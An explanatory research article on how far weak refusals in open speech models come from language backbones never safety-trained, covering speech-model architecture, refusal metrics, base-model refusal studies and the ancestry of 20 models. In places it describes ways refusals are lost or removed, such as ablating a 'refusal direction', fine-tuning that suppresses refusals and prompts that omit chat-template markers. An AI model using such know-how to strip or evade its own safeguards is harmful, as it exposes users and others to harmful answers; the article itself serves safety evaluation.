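# How far weak refusals in speech models come from language backbones that were never safety-trained

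## How speech models are built on language models, and three ways refusals can be missing

A speech model is a language model extended to accept speech, and often other sounds, as input. Researchers also call them audio-language models, large audio-language models (LALMs) or audio large multimodal models. Most open speech models are built on an existing text language model, called the backbone, which still produces the words of every answer.

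Some open speech models answer harmful spoken requests that a good text chatbot would decline. This is commonly explained as speech training damaging the text model's safety, which is possible only if the text model already refused such requests. Several open speech models were built on text models with little or no training to refuse. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the parts of a speech model, which of them the speech training changed, and what the evaluators counted.

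### Encoder, adapter and backbone

In a cascade, the older way to talk to a language model, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) calls this a strong baseline for many tasks. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and emotional state, errors accumulate from one system to the next, and running the systems in sequence takes time. A speech model skips the transcript and feeds a representation of the sound directly into its language backbone.

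*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into an acoustic encoder, an alignment projector (more often called an adapter) and the backbone. The encoder is a neural network that turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Developers rarely train one from scratch. For example, the encoder of Qwen2-Audio, a widely tested open model from Alibaba, began as the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each vector from Qwen2-Audio's encoder covers about 40 milliseconds, according to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), so a four-second question becomes about 100 vectors.

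A text model can't interpret those vectors directly, so the adapter converts them into the format of the backbone's embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent pieces of text. It often shortens the sequence too. The adapter can be small. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), performance stopped improving once the adapter reached about 122 million parameters, while backbones usually have billions. The backbone then processes the converted speech together with any text in the prompt and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

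Other models use discrete speech tokens. A further step replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, turning speech into a string of symbols. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) gives two common sources of these symbols, tokenizers like HuBERT, whose symbols resemble speech sounds, and audio-compression networks like EnCodec. Developers add the symbols to the backbone's vocabulary as if they were new words. *Beyond Transcription* (2026) points out that this removes the need for a separate stage to train an adapter, but the backbone must then learn what the symbols mean. Continuous vectors leave the backbone's architecture unchanged, according to *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024). *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN as continuous, and SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice as discrete.

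### Which parts the speech training changes

Speech adaptation means all the training between the original text model and the finished speech model. Chu and colleagues describe three stages for Qwen2-Audio. Pretraining teaches audio tasks such as transcription and translation. Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) then uses curated examples of requests and good answers to teach the model to converse. The last stage is preference training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which annotators mark one good and one bad answer to the same input, and training makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one. Chu and colleagues report that this stage improved factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", which may or may not include refusing. Many other speech models have no preference stage.

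Developers also choose which weights to update in each stage. *FireRedAudio* (2026), from the FireRed Team at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, gives an unusually full training schedule for a speech model with Qwen3.5-9B as its backbone. The learning rates in the table set how far each training step can move the weights.

| Stage | Training volume (billion tokens) | Backbone | Encoder and adapter |
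|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter alignment | 180 | frozen | adapter only, 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Encoder adaptation | 390 | frozen | both, 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Unified mid-training | 990 | trained, 3×10⁻⁵ | both, 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Multitask post-training | 511 | trained, 3×10⁻⁵ | both, 1×10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | 591 | trained, 1×10⁻⁵ | both, 3×10⁻⁵ |

The backbone was frozen for the first 570 billion tokens. For the remaining 2.1 trillion or so, all its weights were trained, though in smaller steps than the audio parts. The team also mixed in text without audio (200 billion tokens in mid-training, 60 billion tokens of text instructions in post-training) so that the model would keep its language ability and keep following instructions. Whether a mixture like this also preserves refusals depends on whether the text includes examples of them.

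Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a middle course between freezing a backbone and training all of it. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Although LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full training, it can still remove refusals.

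The choice affects how a tester can determine whether weak refusals come from the backbone or from speech training. If the backbone stayed frozen throughout and the request arrives as text, the encoder and adapter play no part in the answer. Given the same prompt format and settings, the speech model then behaves exactly as the original text model did, so speech training cannot have removed any refusals on text. With LoRA, a tester can switch off the added matrices to recover the original model. After full training, the tester needs a saved copy of the original for comparison and has to know which copy the training started from.

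### The text model before it heard anything

Text models are also trained in stages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and the earliest one developers usually release is the base checkpoint, saved after pretraining on large amounts of text. A base model is trained only to continue text plausibly, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it to answer. Safety training, which deliberately teaches a model to refuse or deflect harmful requests, can happen during instruction tuning, after it, or not at all.

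Meta's report on its second generation of open models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes the full sequence. Meta left the pretraining data largely unfiltered for toxic content and warned that anyone deploying the base models should first apply "significant safety tuning". It tuned its own chat versions for safety in three ways. It trained them on written examples of safe answers to provocative prompts, used reinforcement learning from human judgements of which answer was safer, and had the model produce safer answers by putting a cautionary instruction in front of the prompt, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) were more open in *Olmo 3*, releasing the checkpoints from every stage of their model family so that outsiders can test each one separately.

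A base checkpoint can have several descendants, and comparisons can go wrong when they confuse a speech model's ancestor with a sibling. The ancestor is the exact checkpoint from which the developers initialised the backbone. A sibling is another checkpoint made from the same base, such as a chat release, that the developers did not use. Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, for example, have nearly the same name but differ in safety training. Arora and colleagues observe that many speech models start from a text model that has already had instruction or preference training, but this doesn't establish whether a particular model did. Training for conversation doesn't guarantee safety training either, since Vicuna, a popular chat model, had very little of it.

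### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Evaluators send a model a list of harmful requests and classify the replies. Two rates come out of this.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the harmful-answer rate is the share that get a harmful answer. They do not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither. A model may misunderstand the request and talk about something else, or it may give general, harmless information and leave out the dangerous part, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes as a deliberate aim of training. For this reason, the automatic judge WildGuard labels refusal and harm separately, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explicitly warns that a reply which does not refuse "has not necessarily complied". The distinction is especially important for speech, because a model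 that hears badly gives many irrelevant replies, which lower its harmful-answer rate even though they are not refusals.

The meaning of a refusal rate also depends on which requests it covers. The test set XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses only the 250 safe prompts for its over-refusal figure, so a low refusal rate is good in that case.

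Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. To account for this, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, asked each of 350 questions five times. Their per-attempt rate is the share of harmful answers among the 1,750 replies. Their per-question rate is the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five tries. The per-question rate is never lower than the per-attempt rate and can be up to five times as high. If the per-attempt rate is 10%, the per-question rate is 10% when the harmful answers all come from the same tenth of the questions, 50% when each comes from a different question, and about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) when every attempt independently has the same chance of a harmful answer. One paper's per-attempt rate can therefore differ greatly from another's per-question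 rate even if the models behave the same way.

The studies also used different judges. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe text. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted replies scoring 4 or 5 as harmful. Their set of plainly worded requests has only 50 items, so a single reply moves the result by two percentage points. Comparing models within one study is much safer than comparing them across studies.

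Most papers call the harmful-answer rate the attack success rate, or ASR, even when the "attack" is only a plainly worded question. In speech research, ASR has long meant automatic speech recognition. Chu and colleagues use it in that sense, and "ASR data" in a training recipe means recorded speech with transcripts. Papers about the same model can use ASR in either sense.

### Three explanations of a weak refusal

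Suppose a tester has 100 plainly worded harmful requests, each as text and as a recording, and gets the following numbers. They are invented.

| Model | Form of the request | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat release from the same base (a sibling) | text | 95 |
| Ancestor of the speech model | text | 60 |
| Speech model | text | 45 |
| Speech model | speech | 25 |

The speech model fails to refuse 75 spoken requests. The last three rows divide these up:

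75 = (100 − 60) + (60 − 45) + (45 − 25) = 40 + 15 + 20

The 40 are inherited weakness, requests that the ancestor already failed to refuse as text before any audio training. The 15 are adaptation loss, requests that the ancestor refused as text but the speech model no longer refuses as text. The remaining 20 are the speech-input effect, requests that the speech model refuses when they are written but not when they are spoken.

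If the tester instead uses the sibling as the baseline, perhaps because it is the best-known model in the family, refusals on text appear to fall from 95 to 45. The tester would then attribute 50 lost refusals to the speech training, which removed only 15. The other 35 are a difference between two text models and have nothing to do with audio.

A fall from 60 to 45 refusals may combine, say, 25 lost refusals with 10 new ones on requests that the ancestor answered. The adaptation loss is then strictly 25, and the speech training has also repaired some inherited weakness. Detecting this requires comparing both models' replies to the same requests, because refusal rates show only the net change. Speech input can also increase refusals. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models declined plain harmful requests more often in audio than in text. Part of the speech-input effect may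 come from mishearing, so reports should give the harmful-answer rate alongside the refusal rate.

Yang and colleagues used this design, testing a text model on text, the speech model on text, and the speech model on speech. In one of the text conditions, they kept the instruction close to the one that accompanied the recordings, which is a sensible precaution because wording alone can shift how often a model refuses. The validity of the design depends on which text model is used in the first comparison.

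The three explanations call for different repairs. If the backbone never learned to refuse, developers have to teach it to, with safety examples or preference data of the kind Meta used. If refusals were lost during speech training, developers might have kept them by freezing the backbone, mixing in some of the earlier training data, or training on answers that the original text model generated. Arora and colleagues list the last two as measures against forgetting in general. The choice of audio examples also seems to matter. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) found that harmless training data can suppress refusals, but that a different selection of harmless data can leave them in place.

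When a model refuses harmful requests in text but not in speech, developers can use a technique that Arora and colleagues call implicit alignment. The speech model learns to answer a recording the way its underlying text model answers the transcript. If the text model refuses, this should carry the refusal over. But if the text model complies, the technique teaches the speech model to comply too, as does training on the text model's own answers. Developers therefore have good reason to test the text model on the harmful requests, in text, before starting any speech training.

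## What it means for a backbone to lack safety training

A text model can learn to refuse harmful requests in several ways, including through training that wasn't intended to make it safe. Distinguishing four degrees of safety training is therefore more useful than sorting backbones into "aligned" and "unaligned", which hides these differences.

| Degree | What the training taught | Example |
|---|---|---|
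| Base checkpoint | continuing text from a large corpus | Llama 2 7B |
| Instruction tuning only | answering requests, with few or no refusals among the examples | Alpaca |
| Copied refusals | imitating a safer chatbot, including the times it declined | Vicuna |
| Deliberate safety training | refusing, through examples, preferences or rewards chosen for that purpose | Llama 2 Chat |

The line between backbones with and without safety training is not sharp. Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford University, is a version of LLaMA (the predecessor of Meta's Llama 2) tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. If the OpenAI model declined any of those instructions, Alpaca was trained on those refusals too.

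A model's name doesn't show how much safety training it had. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 gave substantial help with 67% of them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a compliance rate of about 70% for version 0.3 on another set of harmful requests. Both versions are official instruction-tuned releases from Mistral. The company has not disclosed its alignment data, so outsiders can't tell whether it left refusals out or tried to teach them and failed.

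A model labelled "base" may now have had some safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) put refusals into the pretraining corpus by rewriting the web texts with the worst safety scores as dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each segment of the pretraining text. It describes SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, as the only safety-pretrained model available to the public, so safety pretraining is unlikely to explain the behaviour of many speech models. Filtering harmful text out of the corpus is much more common, but it doesn't directly show a model how to decline.

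### Vicuna and its copied refusals

Vicuna is the hardest model to classify as safety-trained or not. LMSYS, a group of researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities, released it in March 2023. According to *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The training counted errors only on ChatGPT's replies, so Vicuna learned to reproduce those and not the users' messages. Where ChatGPT had refused a request, Vicuna was trained to reproduce the refusal too.

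Vicuna's training data included refusals only for the harmful requests that ChatGPT's users happened to make and then chose to share. LMSYS also removed some "inappropriate or low-quality samples", which could have included some of these refusals, and it did not publish a count of those that remained. A developer doing deliberate safety training would look for kinds of harmful request that the model still answers and write examples of refusing them. LMSYS described no such stage in its fine-tuning, which took one day on eight GPUs.

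Vicuna's makers wrote that it had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety", and they put OpenAI's moderation filter in front of their online demo to catch inappropriate messages from users. The filter isn't included in Vicuna's weights, so a speech-model developer who downloads them gets none of its protection. Many of Vicuna's makers later worked on *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which listed Vicuna and Alpaca as "open models without safety-related training". That fairly describes what the makers did, but it leaves out what Vicuna could have picked up from ChatGPT.

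Tests on text show that Vicuna learned to refuse some unsafe requests, but far less reliably than the best safety-trained models of the time. In *SORRY-Bench*, Vicuna-7B v1.5 gave substantial help with 35% of the unsafe requests, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5 (a later relative of the chatbot that Vicuna imitated), 18% for Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, and 12% for the largest Llama 2. *HarmBench* (2024) included a subset of requests put to the models without any attack. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 52% of these at 7 billion parameters and 43% at 13 billion, while Llama 2 Chat models of about the same size did so for 3% and 9%. Alibaba's Qwen chat models fell in between, at 34% with 7 billion parameters and 37% with 14 billion, so being a chat release doesn't ensure that a model refuses as reliably as Llama 2 Chat.

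Conversations on LMSYS's public website provide some evidence from ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues took the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter flagged a user message and counted how many also had a flagged reply from the model. The filter flagged a reply in 13,463 of 15,925 such conversations (85%) for Vicuna-13B, and in 53 of 831 (6%) for Llama 2 13B Chat. The gap is very large, although the samples are not matched, because different people were talking to each model and most of Vicuna's flagged conversations were sexual. The same paper includes a safety test with 50 conversations, but these are attempts to get around refusals, so the test provides little evidence about plainly worded requests.

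However, a weak score doesn't show that a model lacked safety training. Llama 3 70B, which Meta did train for safety, scored 35% in *SORRY-Bench*, the same as Vicuna-7B, and GPT-4o scored 30%. The benchmark includes categories such as legal advice, which most chatbots provide, and others on which developers disagree. OpenAI's published guidelines, for instance, allow GPT-4o to discuss adult topics. A model may therefore answer a request either because its developers decided it should or because they never considered the question.

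The 2023 announcement of Vicuna describes a model built on LLaMA, while version 1.5, which *SORRY-Bench* tested, is built on Llama 2. The harmful-answer rate measured for version 1.5 may not hold for a speech model that uses an earlier Vicuna.

### Base checkpoints often refuse

Researchers have commonly assumed that a base checkpoint has no refusals to lose. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), an influential paper, states that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". If this were true, a speech model trained from a base checkpoint could not suffer adaptation loss.

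The same paper, however, contains evidence that base models already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It studies the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on the two kinds of request. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. An appendix reports a test of base models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Their activations lined up with the direction on the harmful instructions but not on the harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Safety training therefore seems to make use of a representation that base models already have.

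*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested refusal directly by giving 100 harmful instructions to three base checkpoints (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model made from each. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not refusing at random.

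The chat model for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna v1.1. If the 90% is a plain average over the three chat models, Vicuna must have refused at least 70 of the 100 instructions, because the other two can have refused at most 100 each. LLaMA itself refused about half, so some of Vicuna's refusals may come from its base model and not from ChatGPT. But LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations.

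Base models may refuse requests because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text. Pages that quote ChatGPT include many refusals, which end up in the pretraining data even if nobody selects them. This could explain the refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which often sounded like a chatbot's, since both models came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It can't explain LLaMA 1's refusals, because that model's web data was collected before then. In a follow-up test posted under the study, Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests.

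Chatbot text probably adds to a tendency to refuse that base models already had. One commenter on the study suggested that this tendency arises because the prompts present the model as an "assistant", and assistants in ordinary human writing sometimes turn down harmful instructions. The two newer models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, also had less ordinary pretraining. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the generation after Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that includes instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 had similar data, its "base" checkpoint had already been trained on answering instructions. Kissane and colleagues accept this as a limitation and say that it blurs the line between base and chat models.

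None of these experiments tested Qwen-7B, Alibaba's first-generation base checkpoint from 2023. The Qwen 1.5 model that Kissane and colleagues tested is a generation newer and about one-fourteenth the size, so its behaviour is a poor guide to Qwen-7B's.

Base models can refuse harmful requests, but many fail to refuse about half of them or more. A speech model built on one could therefore inherit much of its weakness at refusing, though speech training could also remove some of the refusals the base model had.

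### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) partly explain why base models refuse so unevenly even if they can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The team gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies were harmful. They then repeated the test with the opening words of each reply already written, leaving the model to continue.

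| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base, harmful replies | Gemma 7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied refusal opening, the chat versions gave harmful replies to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma). An opening of about five words is therefore enough to bring a base model close to a safety-trained one. Qi and colleagues think this works because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, a pattern any model can learn from pretraining. The base models mostly lack the tendency to start with a refusal. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the chat and base versions assigned to the tokens of a harmful answer, the two differed most over the first few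 tokens.

This helps explain how Vicuna could learn to refuse from ChatGPT conversations. It may mostly need to copy how ChatGPT begins its replies to harmful requests, at least for requests like those in the training data. This also suggests that such refusals are easy to lose, since later training only has to change how replies begin.

The low figures in the table do not describe how a base model behaves in use, because nobody supplies those opening words when a person asks it a question. For a speech model built on Llama 2 7B base, the relevant starting point is 68.6%. Because GPT-4 was judging harm, a reply that apologised and then became irrelevant would also have counted as safe.

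### Why base models are hard to score

A chat model takes its input in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model has no agreed format, so the tester has to choose one, and the choice can determine the result. Kissane and colleagues found that Qwen 1.5 base worked well with Qwen's chat template, but Gemma 2 base, given Gemma's template, mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The researchers got usable answers from Gemma by changing the label for the model's turn from "model" to "assistant" and adding colons.

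A prompt can make a model refuse more often without any further training. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the tester added Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant talking to a curious user. Many of the refusals with the introduction amounted to claims that it did not understand or was not capable. Kissane and colleagues had removed this introduction when testing LLaMA because it can cause refusals by itself. Some of Vicuna's refusals may therefore depend on the introduction, and a speech model built on Vicuna could lose them by using a different prompt.

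Even safety-trained models can give harmful answers more often when a prompt leaves out the chat template's markers. In *SORRY-Bench*, omitting them raised the harmful-answer rates of Llama 2 and Gemma chat models by 7 to 30 percentage points, while the Llama 3 models hardly changed. A tester who gives a chat model and its base version the same prompt without these markers may therefore underestimate the difference between them.

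Incoherent replies make it hard to measure how often a base model complies with harmful requests. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to Falcon3-7B-Base, a base checkpoint with no instruction or safety tuning. Llama Guard 3 labelled 73% of the replies unsafe, but the researchers warn that a large part of this output is "degenerate continuation rather than compliance". For example, when asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the model produced an unrelated Java file, which Llama Guard 3 still labelled unsafe. A search for refusal phrases found only 10 refusals among the 200 replies. Falcon therefore rarely refuses, but 73% is probably too high an estimate of how often it helps with harmful requests, and the true rate is unknown.

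*SORRY-Bench* has the opposite problem. It sorts replies into only two categories and counts any reply that gives no substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense. Llama Guard's label for the Java file made Falcon look more dangerous, whereas this rule would have made the model look safer.

The judges disagree even on replies that make sense. Bunin and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a modern counterpart to Vicuna in that it was trained on the outputs of a safety-aligned model. Llama Guard labelled 52% of its replies unsafe, well below Falcon's 73%. A second judge, Qwen3Guard, found almost no difference, with 71% for the DeepSeek model and 70% for Falcon. *SORRY-Bench* compared several scoring methods with human labels on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. Searching for refusal phrases scored 37, an earlier version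 of Llama Guard 39, WildGuard 61, and a small model trained specifically for the job 81. Kissane and colleagues relied on refusal phrases, though they read through replies as a check, and they advise against putting much weight on the exact rates.

### A test for "never safety-trained"

Given all this, whether a backbone had safety training and whether it refuses need separate answers, based on separate evidence.

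This classification is based on what developers have published about a model's training. A checkpoint counts as never safety-trained if no stage of its training, including pretraining, used data or rewards chosen to make it refuse. A model with copied refusals can still meet this definition, because nobody chose them for that purpose, but its entry should mention them. Vicuna is therefore listed as never safety-trained, with copied refusals. When the developers have published too little to tell, as with Mistral's instruct models, the entry is "undisclosed", and it stays that way even if the model has a high harmful-answer rate.

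Evidence of how a backbone behaves has to come from testing the exact checkpoint on harmful requests, plainly worded and in text. The tester should use the speech model's prompt format, and also the checkpoint's own format if it has one, because any difference between the two sets of results comes from the prompt, not from training. Each reply should be classed as a refusal, a harmful answer, or neither, and a person should read a sample of the replies. The test also needs harmless requests, since a model that declines everything would otherwise look safe.

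Inherited weakness can be calculated only from the backbone's measured behaviour. Suppose a base checkpoint refused 90 of 100 harmful requests in text, and a speech model built on it refused only 50 of them when they were spoken. At most 10 of the 50 missing refusals could be inherited, even if the checkpoint had never been safety-tuned. The rest would have come from the speech training or from the switch to spoken input.

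## Which checkpoint each open speech model started from

To find out how much of a speech model's weakness at refusing came from its language backbone, a tester has to know which checkpoint the model started from. Developers often give only a family name, such as "Llama 3" or "Qwen-7B", which doesn't show whether they used the base checkpoint or a chat version.

A speech model's ancestor is the last checkpoint before any audio training. SALMONN's ancestor is Vicuna rather than LLaMA, the older model that LMSYS made Vicuna from. Qwen-Audio-Chat's ancestor is the text model Qwen-7B, because Alibaba had already trained the intermediate model, Qwen-Audio, on audio.

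*Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Alibaba models for transcription and audio analysis whose language part comes from a Qwen model that also had vision components, which were left out. Some layers of the audio encoder were initialised from a second language model, Qwen3. The origin of the language part matters far more for refusals, because that part writes the answers.

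### How to identify an ancestor

The developers' own technical report is the best place to start, but it may name only the model family. A model card, the description page for a released model, can be more specific. *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes DiVA, a speech model built on Llama 3. For a later and smaller DiVA, Hugging Face's *Model Card for Diva Llama 3.2 1B* lists the parent model as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Confusingly, this field is called "base_model", although the parent is a chat release.

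Other model cards are vaguer. *Model Card for Diva Llama 3* (Held, 2024) gives only "Llama 3" for an experimental version of DiVA. The names uploaders choose can also mislead. The page *deval-core/base-eval*, from the hosting company Featherless, has "base" in its title but describes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model tuned for helpfulness and safety.

A configuration file lists a model's dimensions, which can rule out the wrong size or generation. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports that Qwen-7B has 32 layers, while the language model inside Alibaba's later Qwen2.5-Omni has 28. But a chat release normally has the same dimensions as its base checkpoint. One DiVA model's configuration on Hugging Face lists a Llama with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which fits both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B.

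Subtracting each candidate checkpoint's weights from those of a speech model's backbone can show whether the model started from a base or a chat checkpoint. If the developers kept the backbone frozen, the difference is exactly zero only for the checkpoint they started from. If they used LoRA, the matrices they didn't adapt should still match that checkpoint exactly. In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) adapted only the query and value matrices in Vicuna's attention layers, so every other matrix in the model's backbone should be identical to the corresponding one in the right version of Vicuna.

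Full training changes every weight, so the tester has to look for the nearest candidate instead. Suppose chat training moved the base weights by a vector c, and speech training, starting from the same base, moved them by a vector s. The speech model's distance from the base is |s|. Its distance from the chat release is |s − c|, where

|s − c|² = |s|² + |c|² − 2 s·c

Two unrelated changes to billions of weights are usually almost perpendicular, so s·c is close to zero and the base is nearer than the chat release. The margin can be thin. With |s| = 10 and |c| = 3, the distance is 10 to the base and about 10.4 to the chat release. If the speech developers' instruction data pushed the weights in a similar direction to the chat training, the chat release could be nearer even though the speech model started from the base. In this example, that would happen if the cosine similarity between s and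 c were above 0.15. Weight comparison is therefore close to conclusive for frozen and LoRA-trained backbones, but much less so after long full training.

### Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio

*Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says that its language model was "initialized using pre-trained weights derived from Qwen-7B". This almost certainly means the base checkpoint, because Alibaba called its chat release Qwen-7B-Chat and "pre-trained" describes the stage before chat training. The order of the speech training also fits, since the developers taught the model to converse only in the last stage, when they added "Chat" to its name.

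"Derived from" leaves a little doubt, because Alibaba could have used an internal variant. Comparing the weights would be an easy way to check. In the first training stage, Alibaba froze the language model and trained only the audio encoder, then released the result as Qwen-Audio. If Alibaba used the public Qwen-7B, the language weights of the two models should be identical, apart from any vocabulary entries added for audio tags. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

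In the second stage, the developers froze the encoder and trained the language model on 20,000 instruction examples to produce Qwen-Audio-Chat. They wrote demonstrations for each audio task by hand and used GPT-3.5 to generate more questions and answers from the text labels. They also added audio dialogues and some text-only instructions. Chu and colleagues don't mention any safety data. GPT-3.5 may have refused an occasional request, as ChatGPT did in Vicuna's training conversations, but questions about labelled audio clips would rarely have led to a refusal.

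Qwen2-Audio's starting checkpoint is less certain. In their 2024 report, Chu and colleagues write that the model "still incorporates" Qwen-7B and cite Alibaba's report on the first Qwen generation. They don't specify whether they used the base or chat version, or which weights they trained at each stage. Base is the better guess, because "still" suggests the same checkpoint as in Qwen-Audio and Qwen-7B was the base model's name.

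The 2024 report is more specific about preference training. Each example in the DPO stage consists of an input x that includes audio, a good answer y₁ and a bad answer y₂. Training minimises the average of

−log σ( β log [P(y₁|x) / P₀(y₁|x)] − β log [P(y₂|x) / P₀(y₂|x)] )

Here P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a fixed copy of the same model, saved before this stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences from the copy affect training.

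Refusals enter this calculation only if some inputs are requests that the model should decline. Chu and colleagues don't describe any such inputs or mention refusing among their aims for this stage. They describe their instruction data only as carefully curated and high-quality. Either set could have included safety examples. Peng and colleagues got no harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio to 50 written requests, which is weak evidence that at least one set did. But Qwen-7B may already have refused many of these requests, and only testing that checkpoint could show whether the later training added anything.

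### The origins of 20 speech models

The table uses the degrees of safety training described earlier, from base checkpoints to deliberate safety training. The first six rows are based on the developers' own reports, and the next twelve on descriptions by outside researchers, which are less reliable. "Undisclosed" means the developers left something out of their report, and a dash means the answer is not established.

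| Speech model | Ancestor | Ancestor's safety training | What the developers trained | Safety data added later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen-7B, base | base checkpoint | encoder, then language model | none mentioned | Chu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B, probably base | base checkpoint, if so | undisclosed | undisclosed | Chu and colleagues |
| SALMONN 13B | Vicuna 13B | copied refusals | adapter and LoRA | none listed | Tang and colleagues |
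| DiVA | Llama 3 8B, almost certainly Instruct | deliberate, if so | audio parts only | none | Held and colleagues |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | language part of a Qwen model, release not named | – | all parts, at different stages | – | *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* |
| FireRedAudio | Qwen3.5-9B, base or chat unclear | – | all parts, backbone frozen at first | – | FireRed Team |
| SpeechGPT | Vicuna-7B or LLaMA-13B | copied refusals or base checkpoint | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
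| Spirit LM | Llama 2 7B | base checkpoint | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
| GLM-4-Voice | GLM-4-9B-Base | base checkpoint | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
| VITA-1.0 | Mixtral 8x7B v0.1 | base checkpoint | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
| VITA-1.5 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | chat release, degree unclear | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | chat release, degree unclear | audio parts only | – | Peng and colleagues |
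| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | deliberate | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1, possibly 8B Instruct | deliberate, if so | audio parts only | – | Foo and Lee |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | Llama 3.1, base or chat unclear | – | – | – | Foo and Lee |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B, base or chat unclear | – | – | – | Foo and Lee |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B, base or chat unclear | – | – | – | Foo and Lee |
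| Voxtral Mini 3B | a Ministral model, base or chat unclear | – | – | – | Foo and Lee |
| SALMONN 7B | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi-Audio | – | – | – | – | – |

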